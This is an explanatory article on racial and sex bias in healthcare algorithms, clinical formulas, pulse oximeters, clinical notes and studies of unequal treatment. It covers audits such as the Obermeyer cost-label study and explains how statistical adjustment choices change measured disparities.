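Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programs are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used commercial products. The industry estimated that such tools were applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

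The researchers had information that outside auditors seldom get: the tool's inputs, its label, its scores and the patients' later health. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients there who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the program, and doctors were prompted to consider it for patients who scored above the 55th.

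At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Since a count of diagnoses depends partly on what doctors notice, the researchers also compared clinical measurements. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, less well controlled diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anemia than White patients.

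The tool did not use race as an input. Its makers had trained it on insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did that about equally well for Black and White patients, so an auditor who checked only its cost predictions would have passed it. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

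Cost was a poor proxy for illness because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score, and predicting cost more accurately would not have changed this.

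Cost was an understandable choice because sicker patients cost more to treat, insurers record costs for everyone they cover, and the programs exist partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

More diverse data would not have solved the problem. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores would have had.

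To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same hospital's patients. All three had the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| What the model predicted | Black patients in this group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
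|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Selecting patients by predicted illness instead of predicted total cost nearly doubled the proportion who were Black. The patients selected by illness accounted for less of the total spending but almost as much of the avoidable cost, which matters more for saving money because these programs mainly work by preventing emergencies. Selecting by predicted avoidable cost captured more of that cost than either of the other methods, so even a hospital that cared only about money had a reason to stop predicting total cost.

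The study's more widely quoted figure comes from a simulation, in which removing the bias raised the proportion of Black patients automatically identified for the program from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced a healthier White patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual health during the year, which nobody could have known in advance, so a real program probably could not reach 46.5%. The 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what changing the label can achieve.

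Doctors had a say in who joined the program, so they could have corrected the tool, but they made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random from groups of patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted illnesses from the same groups would have made it 26.9%. Requiring a human to approve each decision offers limited protection if that person sees only the patients the software has put forward.

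The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess from 48,772 illnesses to 7,758, a drop of 84%. The test slightly favored the new label because it measured success by something similar. Counts of chronic illness also leave out conditions that no doctor has diagnosed, so even the improved label will underestimate the needs of people with the least access to care.

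It is hard to tell how far other companies have followed, because most such products are proprietary. In testimony to the US Senate's finance committee (2024), Obermeyer argued that AI could change medicine for better or worse, depending on how people build and apply it. In June 2026, he discussed the industry's progress since the audit in the KFF podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* Meanwhile, the number of tools that need checking has grown. According to KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 84% of health insurers in a 2025 survey of 16 states reported using AI for purposes such as fraud detection and deciding in advance whether to pay for a treatment. A model trained on an insurer's past approvals would have much the same weakness as one trained on costs.

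### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

Errors can also come from the instruments that supply a model's data. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines two wavelengths of light through it and estimates how much of the blood's hemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Most healthy people have a reading of 95% or more. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs some of the light, so the device may overestimate the blood's oxygen level.

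Pulse oximeters miss low blood oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* notes that the first reports of this problem are nearly 40 years old. It got much wider attention in 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients. Among patients whose oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients had a saturation below 88% in the blood sample.

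Race is only a rough guide to skin tone, so later researchers measured skin tone directly. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip devices that England's National Health Service had lent to COVID-19 patients at home. They took 11,018 readings from 903 patients on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, each just before staff drew blood from an artery. A handheld instrument measured the lightness (*L*) and yellowness (*b*) of the skin on each patient's hand, which the researchers combined into an angle:

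angle = arctan((*L* − 50)/*b*)

At a yellowness of 15, a lightness of 65 gives an angle of 45°, which counts as light skin, and a lightness of 35 gives −45°, which counts as dark.

On average, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with typical dark skin than for patients with typical light skin. Even a difference this small matters near a cutoff. The home scheme told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower. If a patient's true level is 92% and the device's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the reading will be above 94% about 16% of the time. If the device also reads 1.5 points too high on average for this patient, that rises to 40%.

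Devices sometimes showed an oxygen saturation above 94% when the blood sample showed 92% or less, so a patient at home would not have been told to call anyone. Depending on the device, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for patients with lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for patients with darker skin. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin, as expected from a device that reads too high.

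How often low oxygen levels were missed depended on the device as well as on skin tone. The best device missed 7.6% of them in patients with darker skin, while the worst missed 26.9% even in patients with lighter skin. Replacing the worst devices would therefore help patients of all skin tones. The rates may differ for people at home, who are not on ventilators, and the study did not test the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use.

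In 2022, Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues examined whether wrong readings delayed treatment for COVID-19 patients at five US hospitals, which Martin and colleagues did not measure. They used paired readings and blood samples to estimate the true oxygen levels of patients who had no blood sample. They identified 1,903 patients whose estimated level was low enough to qualify them for treatment before staff recognized that they qualified. Staff never recognized this for 24% of them, and more than half of those patients were Black. For the rest, staff recognized it about an hour later for Black patients than for White patients. These figures depend on estimated oxygen levels and do not show how many patients were harmed.

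Many hospital models use oxygen readings to predict which patients will deteriorate. If the oximeter reads too high for patients with dark skin, the model will tend to underestimate their risk unless other data compensate for the error. If the outcome the model is trained to predict is itself an oxygen reading below a set level, the error affects both the input and the outcome, and adding more records from the same oximeters would not correct it.

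Pulse oximeters also help doctors diagnose sleep apnea, in which a person repeatedly stops breathing or breathes too little during sleep. Doctors often count only the interruptions that lower the oxygen reading by a set amount. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes an analysis of two large US studies, in which researchers first identified interruptions from airflow. The proportion that also lowered the oxygen reading by 4% was 21% smaller for Black participants than for White participants in one study and 20% smaller in the other.

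A difference like that can change a diagnosis. If a White patient and a Black patient each have 36 breathing interruptions an hour, and half of the White patient's meet the oxygen criterion, a 20% reduction means that 40% of the Black patient's do. Their official counts would be 18 and about 14. The usual boundary between mild and moderate apnea is 15, so the White patient would be classed as moderate and the Black patient as mild.

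When the researchers scored severity by changes in heart rate, which does not depend on oxygen readings, they found no comparable racial difference. The heart-rate score was also associated with later heart problems or death among Black participants in both studies, while the oxygen scores were not significantly associated with either outcome. These findings make a measurement problem more likely, although Black participants' oxygen may really have fallen less with each interruption, and the comparison used race instead of measured skin tone. Ali Azarbarzin, the first author, thinks the measurement should be accurate for everyone and does not want separate diagnostic thresholds for each race.

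US regulators have known about the problem for years. The FDA's 2013 guidance asked manufacturers to include at least two people with dark skin in their tests, or 15% of participants, whichever was more. Two people are far too few to reveal a moderate difference in accuracy, so the representation gap began in device testing, before any hospital recorded a reading. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* lists a public warning in 2021, expert meetings in 2022 and 2024, and draft guidance in January 2025.

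Under the draft, manufacturers would test more people with a wider range of skin tones. They would classify skin tone both by eye and with the angle that Martin and colleagues used, as the FDA explains. A device that performs comparably across skin tones could carry a prominent statement saying so. MedTech Dive reports that the agency also recommended that companies evaluate models they already sell. The draft does not cover oximeters sold for sport or general wellness, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*, though many people own them.

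The FDA has still not finalized its guidance on pulse oximeters. The agency missed its fiscal 2024 target for issuing a draft, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeters again. In October 2026, it made the final version a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Michael Lipnick and other doctors who work on the problem welcomed the draft but warned that it could have unintended consequences unless the agency refined it, according to Medical Brief. Larger trials cost more, so higher prices are one plausible risk.

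### Patients' own reports of knee pain

In the cases so far, a convenient measurement misrepresented some patients. A different measurement can also reveal something doctors have missed. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* contrasts the usual worry that algorithms reinforce inequality with a model that Emma Pierson and colleagues built to reduce it.

Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than White patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a doctor. Something outside the knee, such as stress or poor access to treatment, may make the pain worse, or the doctor's grade may overlook physical damage. Doctors usually grade these X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and dates from studies of mostly White British patients in the 1950s.

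In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson and colleagues used X-rays and pain questionnaires from about 4,200 people in a US study of knee osteoarthritis. They trained a model to predict patients' own pain scores from the X-rays, rather than doctors' grades, and tested it on people who were not in the training data.

They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of severity could explain. The method compares two regressions. The first estimates the average difference in pain between Black patients and others, *d*₁. The second estimates the difference that remains among patients with the same severity, *d*₂. The share explained is

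1 − *d*₂/*d*₁

The doctors' grades explained 9% of the gap, and the model's predictions explained 43%. If the gap were ten points on the pain scale, 9.1 points would remain among knees with the same grade from a doctor, but only 5.7 among knees with the same score from the model. The researchers found similar results for patients with lower incomes and less education. So a good part of the extra pain seems linked to something visible in the knee that the standard grade leaves out. This matters in practice because doctors consider X-ray severity when they decide who should have a knee replacement.

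The researchers also retrained the model on sets of the same size that left out Black patients, and these models explained less of the racial gap than models trained on a diverse set. Without Black patients, the model had less chance to learn which features went with their pain. But if the label had been the doctors' grade, even a perfectly diverse training set would have taught the model to overlook the features that doctors overlook.

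The model could have accounted for the gap simply by recognizing Black patients from their X-rays and predicting more pain for all of them. A model that only did this would not help identify which Black patients had the worst knees. Before a hospital uses the model to decide on surgery, its predictions therefore have to match differences in pain within each racial group as well as between groups. Surgeons also cannot tell from the model which features of the knee it relies on, so they do not know what they would be treating.

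### Race terms in clinical formulas

Doctors used formulas to predict risk long before they had neural networks. AFT's *Addressing Bias in Clinical Algorithms to Advance Health Equity* traces these formulas from simple scores, such as the Apgar score for newborns, to programs with hundreds of rules. Some formulas include a race term, a number that changes the result if the patient is Black. In 2020 Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones listed more than a dozen such formulas, covering the heart, kidneys, lungs, childbirth and cancer.

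The best-known example is the estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. Measuring this directly is slow, so laboratories calculate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A formula from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had more creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function. Doctors often attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, on weak evidence.

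The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. In the US, adults can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A patient whose estimate would otherwise be 18 had an estimate of 20.9 if recorded as Black, and so couldn't start building up waiting time until the disease got worse.

Those who want to remove race terms argue that race is a social category and that an average difference between two groups is a poor guide to a particular patient. They add that the formulas have no sensible way to handle someone with one Black parent. They also object that race terms can present the effects of poverty or poor care as biological, and that several of the terms make Black patients less likely to receive care.

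In 2021 a task force of US kidney specialists recommended a new formula that did not use race, and laboratories widely adopted it. The national transplant network then told hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. By March 2024 more than 14,000 patients had regained an average of about two years, the Associated Press reported.

Removing the race term did not make the estimates equally accurate across groups. In the study that introduced the new formula, its estimates were slightly too low for Black patients and slightly too high for everyone else, by a little under four units in each case. Adding a second blood test, for a protein called cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between the groups without using race. Chen, Johansson and Sontag's analysis recommends measuring something new in this way as the remedy for noise.

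In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024), Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson argued that a formula's inputs may be less reliable for one group, and that including race can partly correct for this. Their example is the risk of colorectal cancer, which depends partly on whether a patient's relatives had the disease. Black patients' records are less reliable on family history, perhaps because their relatives were less likely to be diagnosed or to tell family members about a diagnosis.

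Here is how it works with invented numbers. There are 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 200 in each have a family history of the disease. Their risk is 10%, and everyone else's is 2%. The records show every family history in group A but only half of those in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No family history on record | 800 | 900 |
| Of these, people who do have one | 0 | 100 |
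| Expected cancers among them | 16 | 26 |
| True average risk | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Prediction without a group term | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Prediction with a group term | 2.0% | 2.9% |

"No family history" is weaker evidence of low risk in group B, because the category includes people whose family history nobody recorded. A formula that ignores group gives everyone in the table a risk of just under 2.5%. If the hospital offers screening to people with a risk of 2.5% or more, nobody in the table will be offered it. With a formula that includes a group term, the hospital will correctly offer screening to the 900 people in group B.

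Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson studied data from 77,836 adults in the southern US and found that a recorded family history predicted cancer better for White participants than for Black participants. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the model's predictions for them and put more of them in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

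The two sides agree more than it seems. The kidney formula's race term made Black patients look healthier and delayed their treatment, while the cancer model's made them look sicker and could lead to earlier screening. Whether a race term helps also depends on which part of the data is worse. The term can correct for inputs that are less complete for Black patients. But if the labels are less complete because doctors miss more of their cancers, the term will lead the model to underestimate cancer in Black patients, as in the earlier example of a group with too few recorded cases. Developers therefore need to know how the records were made before deciding whether to include race. Even then, the term adjusts only the average. It cannot identify which of the 900 people in group B have a family history, so it would be better to ask them again about their relatives.

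### Wording in clinical notes

Models can learn from clinicians' notes as well as from diagnoses and test results, and the wording of a note can express a view of the patient. "The patient claims to have chest pain" describes the same symptom as "the patient has chest pain" but suggests doubt. Similarly, a patient who could not afford the tablets may be described as "noncompliant with medication", which omits the reason.

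Michael Sun and colleagues (2022) searched 40,113 notes about 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical center for negative uses of words such as "noncompliant", "agitated" and "refused". After adjustment for other patient characteristics, Black patients had 2.54 times the odds White patients had of having at least one such description in their notes. For example, if 5% of White patients had one, about 12% of comparable Black patients would. The notes cannot show whether a particular patient was agitated, or whether another clinician would have described the same behavior as frightened.

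The wording of a patient's notes can influence the next clinician who reads them. In an experiment by Anna Goddu and colleagues (2018), 413 medical students and resident doctors read one of two notes about the same fictional man with sickle cell disease and severe pain. The medical facts were the same, but one note used neutral language and the other cast doubt on the patient. Those who read the second note had more negative attitudes toward the man and chose less aggressive treatment for his pain. The researchers could attribute these differences to the wording because that was what they had changed.

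If doctors give less treatment to patients whose notes describe them negatively, the records will contain both the negative descriptions and the lower level of treatment. A model trained on those records can learn that the two go together and recommend less treatment for the next patient with a similar note.

In *Write It Like You See It*, Hammaad Adam and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from clinical notes and found that models could still identify many patients' race from the remaining text, although human experts could not. Models trained on these notes to recommend treatment still reproduced racial differences in treatment. The wording of the notes is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some of the clues were probably medical conditions that are more common in some groups.

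Clinical notes matter more now that developers use language models to turn them into labels, as Khosravi and colleagues did with radiology reports. An unfair description of a patient can end up in the label even if the model extracts the note's content correctly.

### Which causes an audit can identify

An audit gives the clearest evidence about cause when the auditor changes one part of a tool and keeps the rest the same. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they trained three models on the same patients with different labels. The proportion of Black patients in the top group changed, and only the label could have caused that. The oximeter study similarly compared each reading with a blood sample taken from the same patient at nearly the same moment, so differences in how ill the patients were cannot explain the gap between the two.

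Neither design explains what happened before the data reached the tool. Obermeyer and colleagues established that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, but not why. They suggest that some patients lack transport, time off work or child care, that some distrust the health system, and that some doctors treat Black patients differently. They also cite a trial in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. This supports the idea that the doctor-patient relationship affects care, but it does not show how much of the $1,801 gap that relationship explains. Some of the gap could also come from White patients having procedures they did not need. The tool's label is unsuitable in every case, but the hospital's next step would depend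 on the cause.

Audits also cannot reveal motives. The cost tool produced unequal results even though its makers left race out. The data do not show what those makers believed about Black patients, or what the clinicians whose notes Sun and colleagues searched believed. Finding out whether doctors give equally sick patients unequal care requires comparing the treatment those patients receive.

Every audit also depends on a second measurement, which may have its own errors. Blood samples are a good check on oximeters. Counts of chronic illness are a weaker check on a care program, because they come from the same health system as the cost data. Pain has no independent check, and the patient's report is the best evidence available.

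An audit can show who would get a place in a program, but not who would benefit from it. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the sickest patients benefit most from extra care. To test this assumption, a hospital would have to take patients whom the old and new labels rank differently, offer places to some of them at random, and compare the health of those who were and weren't offered places a year later.

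## Studies of whether equally sick patients receive equal care

Hospital records show who received a treatment and give some idea of how ill each patient was. To compare the care of two groups, researchers check how often each group gets a treatment at each recorded level of severity. They then try to account for other differences between the groups, such as age.

### Why overall treatment rates can mislead

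Here is an invented example with 100 patients in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild patients | 80 | 40 |
| Mild patients who get the treatment | 20 (25%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Severe patients | 20 | 60 |
| Severe patients who get the treatment | 15 (75%) | 30 (50%) |
| All patients who get the treatment | 35 (35%) | 35 (35%) |

Patients in group B get less care than patients in group A at both levels of severity. A hospital that looked only at the last line would miss this, because the overall rates are the same. They match only because group B has three times as many severe patients, who are more likely to get the treatment in either group. If the hospital treated group B at group A's rates, 55 patients in group B would get the treatment instead of 35.

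The comparison depends on severity being recorded correctly. Suppose staff record 20 of group B's severe patients as mild, perhaps because nobody ordered the test that would have shown how ill they were, and doctors still treat half of them. Group B now appears to have 60 mild patients, of whom 15 (25%) were treated. This is the same rate as in group A, so the gap among "mild" patients disappears although nobody's care has changed. The gap among severe patients remains, but group B's apparent shortfall in care falls from 20 patients to 10. Mistakes in the other direction can create an apparent gap where care is equal.

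Real patients differ in many ways, so some researchers use a regression, which estimates the difference in care between groups while holding the other recorded characteristics constant. Others match each patient in one group with a similar patient in the other. Exact matches on 300 characteristics are impossible to find, so these researchers often match on a *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a patient with those characteristics belongs to a particular group. Among patients with the same score, the two groups should have similar characteristics on average.

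Many studies report the result as an odds ratio. The odds of treatment are the number of patients treated divided by the number not treated. If 25% of group A get a treatment, their odds are 1 to 3. An odds ratio of 0.77 for group B compared with group A then means that about 20% of comparable patients in group B get it.

### What counts as a disparity

Researchers have to decide which differences in care count as disparities. Many use the definition in *Unequal Treatment* (2003), a report the US Congress requested from the Institute of Medicine, which advised on health policy. The report defines a disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that is not due to access-related factors, clinical need, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment.

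A difference in treatment is not a disparity if it arises because patients understood an operation and declined it, but it may be one if they declined because their doctors explained it badly. The Institute's committee acknowledged that patients' wishes and doctors' explanations influence each other, so these cases are hard to tell apart. In the few studies the committee found on the subject, minority patients refused recommended treatment more often than White patients, but the differences were generally small and did not fully explain the gaps in care.

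The committee excluded differences due to "access-related factors" from its definition of disparity because Congress had asked about differences that insurance and ability to pay could not explain. Later researchers often define disparity differently. Choi (2024), in *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities*, describes an approach that adjusts for health but not for income or education. Under this approach, if Black patients get less care because they are poorer, that difference counts as a disparity.

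Both versions are useful. The committee's version tests whether a health system treats equally ill patients alike when they have the same insurance and income. The later one counts any difference in care between equally ill people, whatever the reason, so it is closer to equal care at equal severity.

### Admission to a children's hospital

*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients*, by Coggan, Bischops and colleagues, is one of the largest recent studies. It examined which of 339,400 emergency visits to a children's hospital in Boston from 2019 to 2024 led to a hospital stay. The hospital admitted 25.5% of White children, 12.5% of Black children and 12.2% of Hispanic children.

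The researchers matched visits at three levels of adjustment. The table gives the odds of admission compared with White children, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Adjustment | Black children | Hispanic children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 (0.43–0.46) | 0.42 (0.41–0.43) |
| Background and medical history | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.59 (0.56–0.61) |
| Also the details of the visit | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) | 0.80 (0.76–0.83) |

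Background included the child's age, language, insurance and neighborhood deprivation. Visit details included the main complaint, vital signs, diagnoses and triage score. Much of the original gap therefore reflects differences in which children came and why, but a substantial gap remains.

The triage score complicates this result. A nurse assigns it soon after arrival, from 1 for patients who need lifesaving help at once to 5 for the least urgent. Black children had 0.70 times the odds of getting a score of 2 compared with White children who had similar complaints and first vital signs. Among children with a score of 2, Black children had 0.86 times the odds of admission compared with White children. Among those with a score of 3, they had 0.67 times the odds.

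If nurses underrate Black children's illnesses, a Black child with a score of 3 is on average sicker than a White child with a 3. Admitting both groups at the same rate at that score would then be unequal care, and the adjusted figure of 0.77 would understate the gap. But nurses can see things that the records leave out, such as how limp or alert a child is. If they scored the children correctly, leaving out the triage score would overstate the gap.

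The gap was larger among publicly insured children, where Black patients had 0.68 times the odds of admission, than among privately insured children, where the figure was 0.96, with an interval that included no difference. The gap was also clearer when a child's heart rate was normal than when it was very abnormal. Coggan and colleagues suggest that bias has more influence when doctors have more discretion. That is plausible, but researchers also learn less about how ill a child is from a normal heart rate, so unrecorded differences in severity could matter more there.

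Distance from the hospital had an even larger effect. Black children had 1.40 times the odds of admission among the quarter of patients who lived nearest, but 0.70 times the odds among the quarter who lived farthest away. One possible explanation is that some White families travel a long way to this specialist hospital because their children have unusually complicated illnesses. The researchers adjusted for transfers from other hospitals and for recorded diagnoses, but these may not capture every reason for the journey.

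### What to adjust for

An analysis can go wrong by adjusting for too little or too much. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call the first error *omitted-variable bias*. It occurs when a study leaves out a factor that legitimately affects the decision and differs between the groups. In the earlier chest-pain example, an unrecorded difference in blocked arteries between men and women would cause this bias.

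The second error is *included-variable bias*, which occurs when a study adjusts for something that is part of the unequal treatment. Jung and colleagues illustrate it with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, a rule that excluded most Black employees and had little to do with job performance. Comparing only employees with the same education could have shown similar promotion rates for Black and White workers, which would have hidden the effect of the rule that the workers were challenging.

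Adjusting for insurance can also hide unequal care. Suppose two groups each have 100 equally ill patients, and in both groups a hospital treats 60% of those with private insurance and 30% of those with public insurance. In group A, 80 people have private insurance, so 54 get the treatment. In group B, 40 have private insurance, so 42 get it. The gap of 12 patients disappears if a study compares only patients with the same insurance. This shows that the difference in insurance explains the gap, but patients in group B are still treated less often than equally ill patients in group A.

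Adjusting for the hospital raises the same problem. Choi mentions an analysis of emergency surgery in which differences in outcomes between Black and White patients shrank substantially after the researchers adjusted for the hospital. If Black patients more often go to worse hospitals, the adjusted comparison shows differences between patients at the same hospital but leaves out the effect of going to a worse one.

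Jung and colleagues propose adjusting only for risk. First, they use all the available information to estimate each person's risk. Then they compare the groups at equal risk with the regression

log-odds of the decision = *θ* + *g*(*risk*)

where *θ* is the difference between a group and the comparison group, and *g* is a curve that describes how the decision depends on risk. Insurance or education can affect the result only as far as it helps to predict risk. Finally, they calculate how much the result could change if an unrecorded factor affected both the risk and the decision.

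They tested this on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, in which officers decided whether to search for weapons. The odds of being searched were about 1.7 times as high for Black pedestrians as for White pedestrians. This ratio fell to about 1.2 after adjustment for everything officers had recorded before deciding, but was about 2 among pedestrians with equal estimated risk of carrying a weapon. The full adjustment hid most of the gap because it included recorded reasons such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. A gap would remain even if an unrecorded factor tripled both the odds of a search and the odds of finding a weapon.

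In medicine, the equivalent of risk would be a patient's chance of having the disease or benefiting from the treatment. But the first step would have to use data from patients whom doctors had chosen to test or treat, and the heart models that Schubert and colleagues studied failed on untested patients. Errors in the diagnoses can also make the risk estimates wrong. Jung and colleagues' method works best when the outcome is clear, as it is when an officer finds a weapon.

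Choi's solution keeps health separate from income and education by weighting patients. The weights balance health between Black and White patients at each level of income and education, but leave the overall differences in income and education in place. Let *e* be the probability that a patient with a given state of health, income and education is Black, and *s* the same probability based on income and education alone. Each Black patient gets a weight of *s*/*e*, and each White patient gets (1 − *s*)/(1 − *e*). Suppose 30% of patients with a particular income and education are Black, but only 15% of those who also have low blood pressure. Each Black patient in the low-blood-pressure group then counts as two patients, and each White patient in that group as about 0.82.

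Choi applied this to 920 Black and 4,460 White intensive care patients to test whether doctors were equally likely to give both groups right heart catheterization, a procedure that threads a tube into the heart to measure pressures. The unadjusted rate was 1.9 percentage points lower for Black patients than for White patients. In one version of the analysis, the rate for Black patients was 1.5 points higher after adjusting for everything, but 0.4 points lower after adjusting for health but not income or education.

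All of these estimates had wide confidence intervals that included zero, so the study does not establish a gap in either direction, but it does show that the choice of adjustment can change even the sign of the estimate. Catheterization is also a poor measure of good care here, because the original study of these patients found that it generally did not help them.

### Pain relief

Pain is an awkward case for measuring severity because the best evidence comes from the patient. Rambachan and Fang (2025), in *Inequities in Opioid Administration by Race and Ethnicity for Hospitalized Patients*, compared the opioids given during 13,058 stays on the general wards of a San Francisco hospital. They converted each drug to the equivalent amount of morphine and adjusted for patients' own pain scores, age, other illnesses, substance use disorders and earlier opioid prescriptions, among other things.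 These are the average daily amounts in milligrams:

| | White | Black | Latino | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 57.9 | 81.3 | 39.8 | 12.9 |
| Adjusted | 128.1 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 66.8 |

Before adjustment, Black patients received more than White patients. After adjustment, they received 44.9 mg less (confidence interval 21.0 to 68.9). The reversal is likely because 55% of Black patients had a diagnosed substance use disorder, compared with 35% of White patients, and people who regularly take opioids need larger doses. Black patients also reported more pain on average. Their greater need hid the gap in the raw figures, as in the example with groups A and B.

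The exact size of the gap is doubtful. Patients received about 46 mg a day on average, but the model's adjusted averages are roughly twice that. A small number of patients on methadone or buprenorphine, which doctors use to treat opioid addiction, received very large amounts and may have distorted the estimates. Gaps also appeared when the researchers left those patients out, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

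The adjustments also raise problems. The researchers used each patient's average pain score over the whole stay, which depends partly on how well the drugs worked. A patient with moderate pain and little treatment may average 4 out of 10, and so may a patient with severe pain and a lot of treatment. The researchers also adjusted for whether doctors had called in pain specialists, which is part of the care being compared. A larger dose of opioids is not always better, so the study cannot show which group received the right amount.

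*Disparities in Pain Evaluation and Treatment During Labor* (2025) found a similar disparity among women giving birth. Black women reported slightly more pain than White women but were less likely to receive pain medication, even after the analysis adjusted for their pain scores and whether they had a Cesarean delivery. Hispanic White women were also less likely to receive it.

### Intensive care for women and men

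*Age-related sex differences in intensive care treatment and outcomes* (Hägglöf, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) examined 303,875 adults admitted to intensive care in Sweden between 2012 and 2024, using a national register that covers every intensive care unit in the country. The study measured severity with the Simplified Acute Physiology Score 3, which uses a patient's condition at admission to predict their risk of death.

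Doctors put 36.1% of men and 31.4% of women on a ventilator through a breathing tube. The table shows the odds for women compared with men of the same age and severity score:

| Patients | Ventilation | Continuous dialysis | Death within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.86 (0.84–0.87) | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.84 (0.76–0.92) | 0.72 (0.61–0.85) | 1.42 (1.32–1.53) |
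| Acute respiratory distress syndrome | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) | 0.57 (0.44–0.72) | 0.77 (0.65–0.90) |
| Sepsis | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) | 0.89 (0.84–0.94) | 1.16 (1.11–1.22) |
| Acute brain injury | 1.09 (1.02–1.17) | 0.55 (0.31–0.93) | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) |

With so many patients, chance is not a plausible explanation for the overall gap. But the gap varied by illness. Women with sepsis were about as likely as men to be on a ventilator, and women with brain injuries were more likely than men to be on one.

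The death rates leave it unclear whether women received too little care. Women who had a cardiac arrest received less treatment than men and died more often, as one would expect if doctors undertreated them. Women with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, also received less treatment but died less often. They may have needed less help than men with the same score.

Results from other countries are mixed as well. *Management and outcomes in women and men weaning from invasive mechanical ventilation* (2026) summarizes an Austrian study in which women were sicker than men on arrival in intensive care and received fewer invasive treatments, but survived about as often. In a German study, men were more likely to receive ventilation than comparably sick women. In a single-center Swedish study, women and men had similar lengths of stay and death rates.

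A gap can also mean that the favored group gets too much care. *Postoperative adverse events after spinal surgery* (2026) found that women went to intensive care less often than men after planned spinal operations but recovered at least as well. The difference in admissions remained after adjustment for age and other illnesses. The paper raises the possibility that some men were admitted to intensive care without needing it. If so, equal care would mean admitting fewer men rather than more women.

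### The same score can mean different things

These comparisons assume that patients with the same score are equally ill. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption for a different score, which rates failure across six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. Among 64,015 intensive care patients in Boston, women's odds of death were about 13% higher than the score predicted, and men's were about 9% lower. Age made a larger difference. At a score of 10, 19.3% of patients aged 18 to 44 died, compared with 24.5% of those aged 75 or over.

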